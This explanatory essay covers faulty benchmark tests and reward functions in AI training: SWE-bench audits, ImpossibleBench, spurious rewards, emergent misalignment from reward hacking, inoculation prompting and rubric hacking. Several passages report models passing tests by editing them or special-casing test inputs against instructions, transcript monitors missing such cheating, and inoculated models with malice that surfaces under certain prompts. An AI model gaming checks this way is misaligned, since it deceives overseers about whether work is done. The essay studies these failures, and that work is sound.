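SWE-bench, released in 2023, measures how well models repair real software. Each task is based on a problem that someone reported and a programmer fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. Some of the tests fail on the old code and should pass after a proper repair, while others check that the repair broke nothing else. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified.

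Even this selection contained many faulty tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in at least 82 (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required details of the solution that the description didn't mention, and in 18.8% they checked for extra functions that it didn't ask for. Another 5.1% had various other faults.

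One task was to make a diagram tool show the types of variables. The tests began by loading a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the task description, so a correct repair that used a different name failed before any test checked the diagram. Another task came from a fix for three separate problems, and its tests covered all three even though its description covered only one.

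The audit examined only tasks that o3 tended to fail. Those tasks are useful for finding tests that are too strict, but tests that accept wrong code would mostly be among the tasks o3 passed. The figure of 59.4% therefore can't be extended to all 500 tasks, and it is of little use for estimating how many tests are too lax.

A model could also pass the tests because its training data contained information about the solution. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new parameter that was not in the description, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had information about the parameter from a later version of the software. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce parts of some task descriptions or original fixes word for word.

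OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation later in 2026 after auditing that one too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the whole set), and engineers in a separate review put the number at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. A private audit reported in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* found that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable, a narrower category than "broken".

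In this second audit, the engineers did find lax tests. In 9.4% of all tasks, they chose "low coverage" as the main fault, meaning that an incomplete repair could pass. By then, the best models were passing 80.3% of the benchmark. If 30% of the tasks are broken, those models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Lax tests could explain some of these passes, and copying could explain others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that the analysis firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' stored histories.

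Both benchmarks are evaluations, so their faults distort published scores. The same kind of test program can also supply training rewards, and then its faults affect what the model learns. Suppose a model writes eight answers to the diagram task. Five are correct, but only one passes, because it happens to name its function `get_annotation`. That answer gets an advantage of 2.65 and the other seven get −0.38. Training therefore discourages the other four correct answers as much as the three wrong ones, and encourages the model to guess names.

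A lax test does more harm in training than in an evaluation. Each incomplete repair that passes adds one undeserved point to an evaluation score, but in training it also makes similar repairs more likely. Robometer's high scores for opening the wrong drawer similarly made robots open it more often.

### Tests that contradict the task

When a test contradicts the written task, a model can pass only by violating the task. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often models do this in *ImpossibleBench*. They took tasks from SWE-bench Verified and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming puzzles, and had a language model alter the tests. In the "one-off" version, one expected result is wrong, for instance 5 instead of 4. In the "conflicting" version, a contradictory test is added alongside the original. The instructions told models to follow the description, to leave the tests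 alone, and to stop and explain if a test was faulty. Any pass should therefore be a violation, so Zhong and colleagues call the pass rate the cheating rate.

On the one-off version of SWE-bench, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks. On the one-off puzzles it cheated on only 2.9%. The table gives rates for three models on the conflicting version of SWE-bench:

| Model | Strict instructions | Looser instructions | Strict, with a way to report a faulty task and quit |
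|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 66% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 50% | 55% | much smaller drop |
| o3 | 49% | – | 12% |

GPT-4.1 cheated rarely, and Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates don't describe current models. Models passed some tasks by editing the tests despite the instruction not to, and others by writing code that treated the tested cases as exceptions. They cheated more often on tasks whose original versions were easier.

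On the conflicting puzzles, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% of the time when told to stop if the tests contradicted the description. The change in wording did not significantly affect scores on the original puzzles, so those scores alone would not have revealed its effect on cheating.

To check that every pass was really a violation, Zhong and colleagues ran each altered SWE-bench test on the original repair and on unchanged code, and removed the task if either passed. This removed 8.8% of the one-off tasks and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. They couldn't check the puzzles this way because they had no standard solutions for them. But OpenAI's audit shows that some SWE-bench descriptions leave the required behaviour open. An altered one-off test may then require something the description permits, in which case passing it isn't a violation.

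Contradictory tests avoid most of this problem, though one published example is less clear-cut than it looks. The task is to make an error message name a missing attribute instead of the property that tried to use it. The original test requires the message to contain the attribute's name, and the added test requires the property's name. A message containing both names would pass both tests, and we might call it clumsy rather than a violation. Not counting such cases as violations could lower the rates somewhat, but it can't explain why giving GPT-5 a way to quit reduced its rate from 54% to 9%.

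Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost nothing but also lowered the models' performance on the original tasks. Making the tests read-only restored performance and stopped models from editing the tests, but other exploits remained possible. Language models that checked the transcripts caught 86–89% of the cheating on the puzzles but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. In one case, the monitoring model accepted "backward compatibility" as a reason for doing the opposite of what the task required.

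### Rewards from a coin toss

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested whether the reward explains why a model improves after training on correct answers. They changed the reward and kept everything else the same. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model with a lot of mathematics in its training data, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. It solved 49.4% of them before this training.

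| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the untrained model gave most often in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer that the model had often given | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin toss gives a model no information about mathematics, but it produced nearly three quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers. This didn't happen with every model. The two OLMo models, from the Allen Institute for AI, improved substantially only with informative rewards, and Meta's Llama models gained little from the spurious rewards or got worse.

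Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, and that most of the reasoning behind them was therefore sound. A model also has to write a complete, readable answer before it can match an answer key, whether the key is right or wrong.

The coin toss is harder to explain. Random rewards give each answer an advantage of zero on average, so the updates that raise and lower its probability should cancel. Most of the rewarded answers may have been correct, but that wouldn't explain the result, because most of the penalised ones would have been correct too.

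They fail to cancel because of *clipping*. GRPO usually makes several updates from one batch of answers, and clipping limits how far each update can change the model. For every word, GRPO ignores upward pushes once the word's probability is more than 1 + ε times its value at the start of the batch, and downward pushes once it is below 1 − ε times that value.

Suppose the clipping parameter ε is 0.2 and a word has a probability of 0.02. If random updates raise the probability above 0.024, clipping allows only decreases, so on average the probability falls back. If it drops below 0.016, clipping allows only increases. For a word with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, but the lower limit of 0.68 still applies. Clipping therefore limits only decreases in the probability of a likely word, which tends to strengthen the model's existing habits.

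Shao and colleagues found one such habit in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which wrote Python code in 65% of its answers before training, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28% for answers without it. After training with rewards assigned by coin toss, 95.6% of answers contained code. When the researchers switched clipping off, accuracy and the use of code no longer rose together, and repeated runs improved or worsened by chance.

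More code can account for about half of the improvement. If answers with and without code had each kept their accuracy, the shift from 65% to 95.6% code answers would have raised the total score from 49.4% to about 59.5%, but it reached 70.8%. Shao and colleagues found that forcing the model to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score to 64.4% without any training. The same opening cut the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. The gain from rewarding the boxed format disappeared when they gave that reward only to answers without Python. The reward for wrong answers still worked on MATH-500 under the same restriction, so other habits must have contributed, possibly including that the trained model repeated itself less.

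### Format and memory

The gains may also be smaller than they appear. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including this one, and found that most reported much lower scores for the untrained models than official or standardised evaluations did. In several papers, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did when tested properly. A model can lose points because the scoring program can't find its answer, and training then raises the score by teaching the model the expected format.

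Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's starting score was low partly because of the template that marks up a text as a dialogue. The untrained model did much better without the template, and most of its apparent improvement during training brought it back to that level.

They also suspected that the model had seen the test problems during training, so they gave it the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked it to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the remaining 40% exactly in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the unfinished problems correctly. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark released after Qwen2.5, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

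So that the model could not rely on memory, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems, such as long expressions with fractions and powers. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved the model's performance on these problems. Random rewards made training unstable and did not reliably improve performance, and rewarding every incorrect answer quickly ruined the model's arithmetic. Wu and colleagues concluded that spurious rewards had mainly helped the model retrieve memorised answers.

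The experiment is good evidence that spurious rewards don't teach arithmetic, but weaker evidence that memorisation explains their gains elsewhere, because a string of numbers and operators differs from a competition problem in many ways besides being new. Shao and colleagues reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept its accuracy when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which it could not have done by recalling memorised answers. But their spurious rewards raised scores by at most 4.5 points on the 2025 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, whose problems were written after the models' training data ended.

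The memory and clipping explanations are compatible, since clipping could strengthen a model's habit of retrieving known answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the retrieval to particular layers of the network. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mostly changes how varied the model's outputs are. Shao and colleagues initially left the exact mechanism open, but made clipping their main explanation in a February 2026 revision.

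A successful training run therefore proves less about a reward than it seems to. Repeating the run with rewards assigned by coin toss shows how much of the improvement depends on the reward being correct. In Shao's experiment, rewarding correct answers raised the score by only 7.7 points more than rewarding answers at random. The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends random-reward runs as controls, along with tests on several model families.

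### Permitting the exploit

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, reported that a model that learned to exploit the checks in the company's own coding tasks also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to tests. When the training prompt described the exploits as acceptable, the model still used them but misbehaved much less in other ways. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) followed this up at the UK AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* and, as their title indicates, found some of the same effect outside a company's production training.

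*Inoculation prompting* means describing or requesting the unwanted behaviour during training and leaving that instruction out afterwards. Wichers and colleagues' *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) sketches why it might work. Suppose a faulty reward favours exploits in 80% of answers, and the model uses them in 5%. Training has to raise the rate by 75 percentage points, and some of that increase will carry over to other prompts. If an instruction already brings the rate to 80%, training doesn't have to raise it.

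If the sketch is right, an instruction that strongly brings out the unwanted behaviour in the untrained model should protect better than a weak one. Wichers and colleagues found this pattern, so a developer can test many instructions with little compute before training, then train with the best. The instruction must not also bring out the wanted behaviour, or it will inoculate the model against that too. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that some instructions fail to bring out the unwanted behaviour, possibly because the untrained model refuses harmful requests. It also reports that trying ten rewordings produced one that worked better.

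Inoculation doesn't remove the behaviour. Another paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting: Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time* (2025), studied models trained on examples of insecure code, which can make a model malicious in general. The inoculated models seemed harmless with an ordinary prompt, so a test using only ordinary prompts would have missed the remaining malice. The prompt "You are evil" easily brought it out, and "You write insecure code" did so to some degree.

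### Does a reward state a goal?

In Anthropic's comparison, the checks rewarded the same exploits with and without permission, so nobody could have predicted the difference by reading the reward function. Alex Turner had argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that it is generally a mistake to read a reward function as a statement of the agent's goal. In Turner's view, a reward strengthens whatever thoughts and decisions led to it. If a person rewards a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin, the rewards strengthen the robot's ways of recognising and moving rubbish. They don't strengthen thoughts about the button, because the robot has had none, so it has no reason to seize the button when it later learns what the button does.

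The usual objection is that training selects agents that get a lot of reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Turner replies that training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, training also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution selected for passing on genes, yet most people don't make that their overriding aim.

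Turner calls an agent a *reward optimiser* if it reliably prefers reward without the finished task to the finished task without reward. ImpossibleBench offers a similar choice, and GPT-5 passed the tests without doing the specified task on more than half of the SWE-bench tasks. But passing earned no reward there, since the models were only being evaluated. They may have learned to make tests pass, one of the things that accompany reward, which would fit Turner's account. To find out whether a model is pursuing reward or passing tests, we would need a task in which passing the tests no longer brings the reward, just as we had to move the food to find out what the rat's reward model had learned.

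Some critics think Turner's argument covers too few algorithms. *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites an objection by the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of them. A program aims at reward by construction if it predicts the reward of each possible plan and picks the plan with the highest. Turner later added a note limiting the essay to methods that adjust a policy directly, without such planning. GRPO is one of these methods, but language models are trained on text about rewards before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have thoughts about reward for reinforcement learning to strengthen. Turner says the essay does not analyse this case.

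The experiments in this section support the weaker half of Turner's view, that the effect of a reward can't be inferred from the goal it appears to specify. Rewards assigned by coin toss specify no goal, yet they changed how Qwen solved problems. The experiments don't show that a reward never specifies a goal. Someone who thinks rewards do specify goals can also reply that the prompt is part of the state, so a model whose training prompt permitted exploits was rewarded for them only in situations where they were permitted. On that reading, the two Anthropic runs had different specifications, so their different results are unsurprising.

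Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will lead to it. Passing tests is in the second group, because programmers want tests to pass as a sign that the software works. If reward only shapes the learner, this mixture is acceptable whenever it produces good behavior, but it becomes dangerous if the trained model pursues passing tests for its own sake.

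Turner's account also risks the circularity that Postman found in the law of effect. If we can only tell which thoughts a reward strengthened by looking at what the model does afterwards, any outcome fits the account. Shao and colleagues avoided this for one habit, writing code in answers, by measuring how often models did it and how accurate those answers were before training. They then forced the models to use code. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B already wrote code in 92% of its answers, but those answers were less accurate than its others. Forcing it to use Python cut its score from 41.6% to 22.2%, and when training on correct answers improved the model, it wrote less code.

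## Rubrics as rewards

Developers often use a *rubric* to reward answers that no test suite can check, such as answers to medical questions. A rubric is a weighted checklist of criteria for each question, and a language model decides which criteria an answer meets. The reward is the share of points the answer earns. A rubric is easier to inspect than a reward model that returns a single number, because anyone can read the criteria and see which ones an answer passed. But in several experiments from 2026, models trained on rubrics earned higher scores while their answers got worse.

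### From criteria to a score

For each criterion, the grader returns a verdict of 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. With weights w₁, w₂ and so on, and verdicts g₁, g₂ and so on, the score is usually the normalised weighted sum

R = (w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

which lies between 0 and 1. Some rubrics also include faults, with negative weights. In the formula used by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, an answer earns points for each fault it avoids, so even an empty answer can score above zero. The formula in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) subtracts points for faults instead.

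Suppose a user reports sudden chest pain, and the rubric gives 5 points for telling the user to call an ambulance. It gives 2 points each for listing possible causes, asking about other symptoms, recommending rest and suggesting that the user note when the pain began. An answer that does everything except mention the ambulance scores 8/13, or 0.62. An answer that mentions the ambulance and recommends rest scores 7/13, or 0.54. The dangerous answer scores higher even though the grader made no mistake. If these two were the only answers in a GRPO group, the dangerous one would have an advantage of 1 and the other −1.

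This is called compensation, because points for minor criteria make up for missing the vital one. In this example, weighting the ambulance criterion above 8 would prevent it. In a rubric with thirty criteria, the vital one would have to outweigh the other twenty-nine combined, and two vital criteria can't both outweigh all the others.

The weighted sum also doesn't reflect how hard each improvement is to learn. Suppose a model could easily learn to recommend rest in every answer instead of one in ten, which would raise its average score by 0.9 × 2/13, or 0.14. Learning to recognise 60% of emergencies instead of 40% would be much harder and would add only 0.2 × 5/13, or 0.08.

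### Grader errors and missing criteria

A high score can mislead because the grader misapplied a criterion or because the rubric omits something that matters. This is the same distinction as the one between faulty code and a badly chosen term in the cleaning robot example. Mahmoud and colleagues measured the two faults separately.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions. They did one run per domain with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) regraded some of the answers with the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training.

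To measure grader errors, the researchers compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart and identified the criteria that the training grader credited only at the later one. The *exploitation rate* is the weighted share of these new credits that all three panel models reject. To look for missing criteria, the researchers had judges rate the answers from 1 to 7 without seeing any rubric.

| Domain and training grader | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training | Change in overall quality, judged without a rubric |
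|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak | 82.9% | 39% → 65% | −2.26 |
| Medicine, strong | 92.1% | 15–21%, no trend | −0.95 |
| Science, weak | 75.8% | 63% → 75% | −1.65 |
| Science, strong | 92.1% | 19–28%, no trend | −0.31 |

The exploitation rate can rise without more errors, because it also goes up when a model runs out of genuine improvements. But with the weak grader, the training score kept climbing after the panel's score had levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the model trained with the weak grader reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong grader was still improving at the end. Exploitation of the weak medical grader also rose in larger versions of Qwen, with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

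GPT-5.4 sorted all 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of error. In 36%, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some. In 35%, the grader credited something the answer did not say, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or the right general topic. The weak grader made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Splitting multi-part criteria might therefore help with either grader.

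Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, had it write ten answers to each question, and calculated how much less probable the same answers were under the model without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. With the weak graders, it stopped shrinking in the middle of training, within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. But this method takes the rubric as given, so it can't detect a missing criterion.

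The last column of the table suggests that many criteria were missing, because quality fell even with the strong grader. In that medical run, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it judged without them. The trained model's answers were more complete (+1.07), but less accurate (−0.85), less relevant (−1.10) and much less concise (−2.91).

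A likely reason is that nearly all the points were for including particular content. In a sample of 500 rubrics, criteria that an answer could meet by containing some fact, disclaimer or piece of formatting carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that required the grader to check whether a claim was true, or that ruled something out, carried 8.6%. Training raised the share of the first kind of criteria that answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, but the share of the second kind they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers also became longer and contained more false claims.

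This is a correlation, since Mahmoud and colleagues did not add the missing penalties to see whether quality recovered. They also ran each training setup only once, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between runs. The judges that preferred the untrained model were language models, and their overall verdicts also need validating.

### Why leaving terms out is not safe

One might hope that an incomplete rubric is at least a safe simplification, so that a model can't raise its score by giving worse answers. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when this is possible. Let J(π) be the expected return of policy π under the true reward, and J̃(π) its expected return under the proxy. The proxy is *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

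J̃(π′) > J̃(π) and J(π′) < J(π)

and *unhackable* if it contains no such pair. Ties are allowed, so an improvement on an unhackable proxy may leave the true return unchanged. A proxy that ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does is unhackable, and so is one that gives every policy the same value. The question is whether there is anything useful in between.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the householder. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the householder. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't.

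The same reasoning applies to the rubric for chest pain, whose possible totals include 7 and 8. If the rubric omits a quality worth more than 1 point, such as making no false claims, then an accurate answer that scores 7 is better than an inaccurate one that scores 8. In general, if an answer can meet any combination of criteria, omissions are safe only if together they are worth no more than the smallest gap between two possible scores. Dividing the points more finely makes that gap smaller, so less can be safely omitted.

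Even the proxy for two rooms fails once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time, while another never cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 60% of the time. The proxy gives the second policy a higher score (0.6 against 0.5), but the householder prefers the first (1.5 against 0.6).

Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. Their theorem assumes Markov rewards and an environment with finitely many states, all reachable, and finitely many actions (at least two). The set of policies must contain an *open set*, which is roughly a policy together with all policies whose action probabilities are close enough to its own. On such a set, if two reward functions are unhackable and neither gives all policies the same value, they rank the policies identically.

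Both returns are linear functions of the policy's discounted visit counts, which Abel and colleagues also used in their procedure. If two linear functions increase in different directions, an open set contains a small step that raises one and lowers the other. The two returns must therefore increase in the same direction, so they have the same ranking.

Skalse's paper and the Alignment Forum post *defining and characterising reward hacking* both give a simpler proof for the case where policies may also depend on the past. If the two rewards are unhackable, some policy is best under both and another is worst under both. An agent can pick one of these two policies at random, with any odds, and then follow it. Suppose some other policy has the same proxy return as a 60% chance of the best policy and a 40% chance of the worst, but the same true return as a 40% chance of the best and a 60% chance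 of the worst. Then picking the best or worst policy with equal odds gives a lower proxy return than this other policy but a higher true return, so the pair of rewards is hackable.

The theorem still applies if we consider only policies close to the maximum, or only nearly deterministic ones, since both sets contain an open set. But for a finite set of policies, Skalse and colleagues proved that an unhackable proxy with a different ranking always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition in that result by requiring that the policies' visit counts don't all lie on one line. Along a line, a linear reward can only rise, fall or stay constant, so a partial simplification is impossible.

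The theorem guarantees that some pair of policies is ranked wrongly, but not that training will move from the better one to the worse. Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition of hackability is strict, perhaps too strict. Under it, a dishwashing reward counts as hackable because it gives no credit for solving climate change, even though a robot that learns to wash dishes is very unlikely to do that. The condition about open sets also may not hold for a language model, because its network can produce only some of the possible policies.

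*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) quotes a looser definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. It requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a reference policy, and calls the proxy hackable only if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. If the untrained model is the reference and judges without a rubric approximate the true reward, Mahmoud's medical results suggest hacking even by this definition.

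### Criteria that must hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that much of the damage comes from the weighted sum, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues blamed missing criteria. The study trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and used HealthBench to measure *coverage*, the score on each question's own detailed rubric, and *appropriateness*, the score on separate criteria that physicians wrote. One such criterion is whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it in text. Training on the weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote a 10,900-character answer that failed both of the physicians' criteria.

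The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical protocol. An answer earns a group's combined weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each group also has a *failure clause*, such as "delays urgent care", and an answer that triggers it loses all of the group's points.

For the chest pain rubric, we could put the ambulance and rest criteria in one group (7 points) and the other three criteria in a second (6 points). The answer that omits the ambulance now scores 6/13, and the one that mentions the ambulance and rest still scores 7/13, so they are ranked correctly. But if the second answer had listed possible causes instead of recommending rest, it would complete neither group and score 0. The dangerous answer would then outscore it by more than before, so the result depends heavily on the grouping.

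The study tested the rewards before training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved each reward by about 1 point, so smaller changes may be noise.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria in groups | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a specific item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
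| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Under the weighted sum, deleting an answer's most important advice and adding an empty mention of some item could raise its score substantially. These edits revealed the incentive without any training, just as comparing a scripted crash with a parked car can reveal a bad driving reward. ProRubric penalizes the needless test, but it deducts no more for deleting the key advice than it adds for naming an item.

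Training then showed how much the combination of verdicts matters:

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, answers 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups, unchanged wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
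| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while shorter answers and new weights recovered almost none. So compensation was a cause of the loss, but the table doesn't show that it was the main one, because even ProRubric stayed 17 points below the untrained model. Points from different groups still add up, so adding material can still raise the score, and ProRubric's answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training.

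The groups may also matter less than ProRubric's design suggests. A grader that read the whole checklist and gave one score did as well as ProRubric, and so did a version of ProRubric with partial credit for each group. None of these rewards scores each criterion separately and adds up the results. In science, however, regrouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, while ProRubric, which also rewrites them, recovered 7.5. The weighted sum caused no such loss in writing, where appropriateness rose by 16 points.

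Physicians wrote the criteria for appropriateness, but a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, applied them. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also had two models compare answers without a rubric. In medicine, both chose the untrained model's answer over that of the model trained on the weighted sum, one in 66% of pairs and the other in 94%. In science, GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model's answer in 90% of pairs and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in only 1%. Either at least one of these judges is badly wrong about science answers, or they are judging different qualities.

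### Dropping criteria at random

A fixed rubric rewards the same trick at every training step. For example, a model can satisfy the criterion "well organised" on thousands of questions by opening every answer with a bulleted summary. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) therefore removes a random part of each rubric at every step, keeping at least three criteria. Within a step, all answers to the same question are scored with the same shortened rubric, so their scores remain comparable.

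They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and tested them every 20 steps on questions from other datasets. The training judge (GPT-4o-mini) and a stronger "gold" judge (Claude Sonnet 4.6) graded each answer. The *proxy–gold gap* is the difference between their scores, and the *overclaim fraction* is the share of criteria that the training judge accepts and the gold judge rejects. On medical questions without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. The gap grew from 29 to 44 points.

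The table gives averages for the 8-billion model over steps 400 to 600, except for the peaks.

| Domain | Criteria dropped | Peak gold score | Later gold score | Later overclaim fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | none | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4 |
| Medicine | about half | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2 |
| Science | none | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3 |
| Science | about half | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 |

Dropout therefore slowed the decline without preventing it. The peaks were nearly the same with and without dropout, so a developer who can afford a gold judge could get most of the benefit by stopping training at the peak. But the gold judge costs 20 times as much as the training judge, and dropout adds no cost. Dropping 20% to 50% of the criteria worked in medicine, but dropping 60% was slightly worse than dropping none. Each setting had only one training run. Without dropout, every science answer late in training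 reached the length limit, so part of that collapse may come from answers that were cut off.

Yang, Guo and colleagues show that dropout doesn't change which answers score higher on average. Removing half the criteria at random halves the expected difference between any two answers' scores, before GRPO rescales them. In the chest pain example, the dangerous answer's average lead shrinks from 1 point to half a point, because the ambulance criterion is removed as often as any other. Dropout also adds noise, which is greatest when an answer's advantage depends on a single heavily weighted criterion. The researchers suggest that this noise makes the model slower to learn tricks aimed at one criterion, but they call this explanation an intuition.

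Duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria all reward a neat summary and each is dropped half the time, all three are missing in only one step in eight. *Block dropout* groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together, so all three are missing in half the steps. It improved the gold score further in both domains and at every model size.

The word "gold" is misleading because this judge is not ground truth, as Yang, Guo and colleagues acknowledge. They rely on the gap between the two scores growing over time, because a constant bias would raise or lower the judge's scores by the same amount throughout. But a judge's bias can depend on the answers. If the gold judge penalized long, formulaic answers more than a physician would, its score would fall as such answers became common, even if the advice had not got worse. The disagreement over science answers shows that capable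 judges can differ this much.

### Attacking a rubric before training

Because writing rubrics by hand is expensive, developers often have a language model generate them. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie et al., 2026) tested generated rubrics on 169 questions that can't be answered from the supplied evidence. As in ImpossibleBench, the honest response is to say that the task can't be done as stated. One question asks for the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19, although the evidence contains no trials on preventing infection. A rubric written by Claude Sonnet gave full marks on one criterion for the answer "0.0%", as if the lack of trials proved that ivermectin has no effect. An answer claiming 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer scored 36.

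For each question, one model generates a rubric without any hint that the question is unanswerable. Claude Opus 5 then reads the rubric and writes an attacking answer, the one it expects to score highest. Claude Haiku 4.5 uses the rubric to score this answer and a prepared honest one. Claude Opus 5 also acts as an "oracle", checking the attacking answer against a certificate that lists what an honest answer must and mustn't claim. The rubric counts as exploited if the attacking answer violates the certificate and scores at least as high as the honest one.

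On 150 of the questions, attackers exploited from 8% of the rubrics from Opus 5 to 26% of those from GPT-5.4-mini. The range was 36% to 98% on 45 especially hard questions, but Qin and colleagues had chosen these because at least two of three reference generators had failed on them. Attackers never exploited the rubrics based on the certificates on the hard questions. This is unsurprising because those rubrics contain the requirements the oracle checks, but it shows that a rubric can state them.

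Adding an instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence reduced exploitation on the hard questions from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5. Exploitation also fell from 36% to 22% for Opus 5 and from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6-sol, though both of these changes could be chance. The researchers didn't check whether the instruction also made rubrics reward refusing to answer questions that have an answer.

The results depend even more on the oracle. With the same 45 rubrics, attacking answers and scores, the exploitation rate was 33% with Opus 5 as the oracle, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6-sol. The other two oracles also flagged every attack that Opus 5 flagged, but all three used the same certificates, so their agreement doesn't prove them right. An audit also found that some of the prepared honest answers left out things the certificates require. The 8% and 26% figures are therefore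 specific to one oracle, which was the same model as the attacker and the best-scoring generator.

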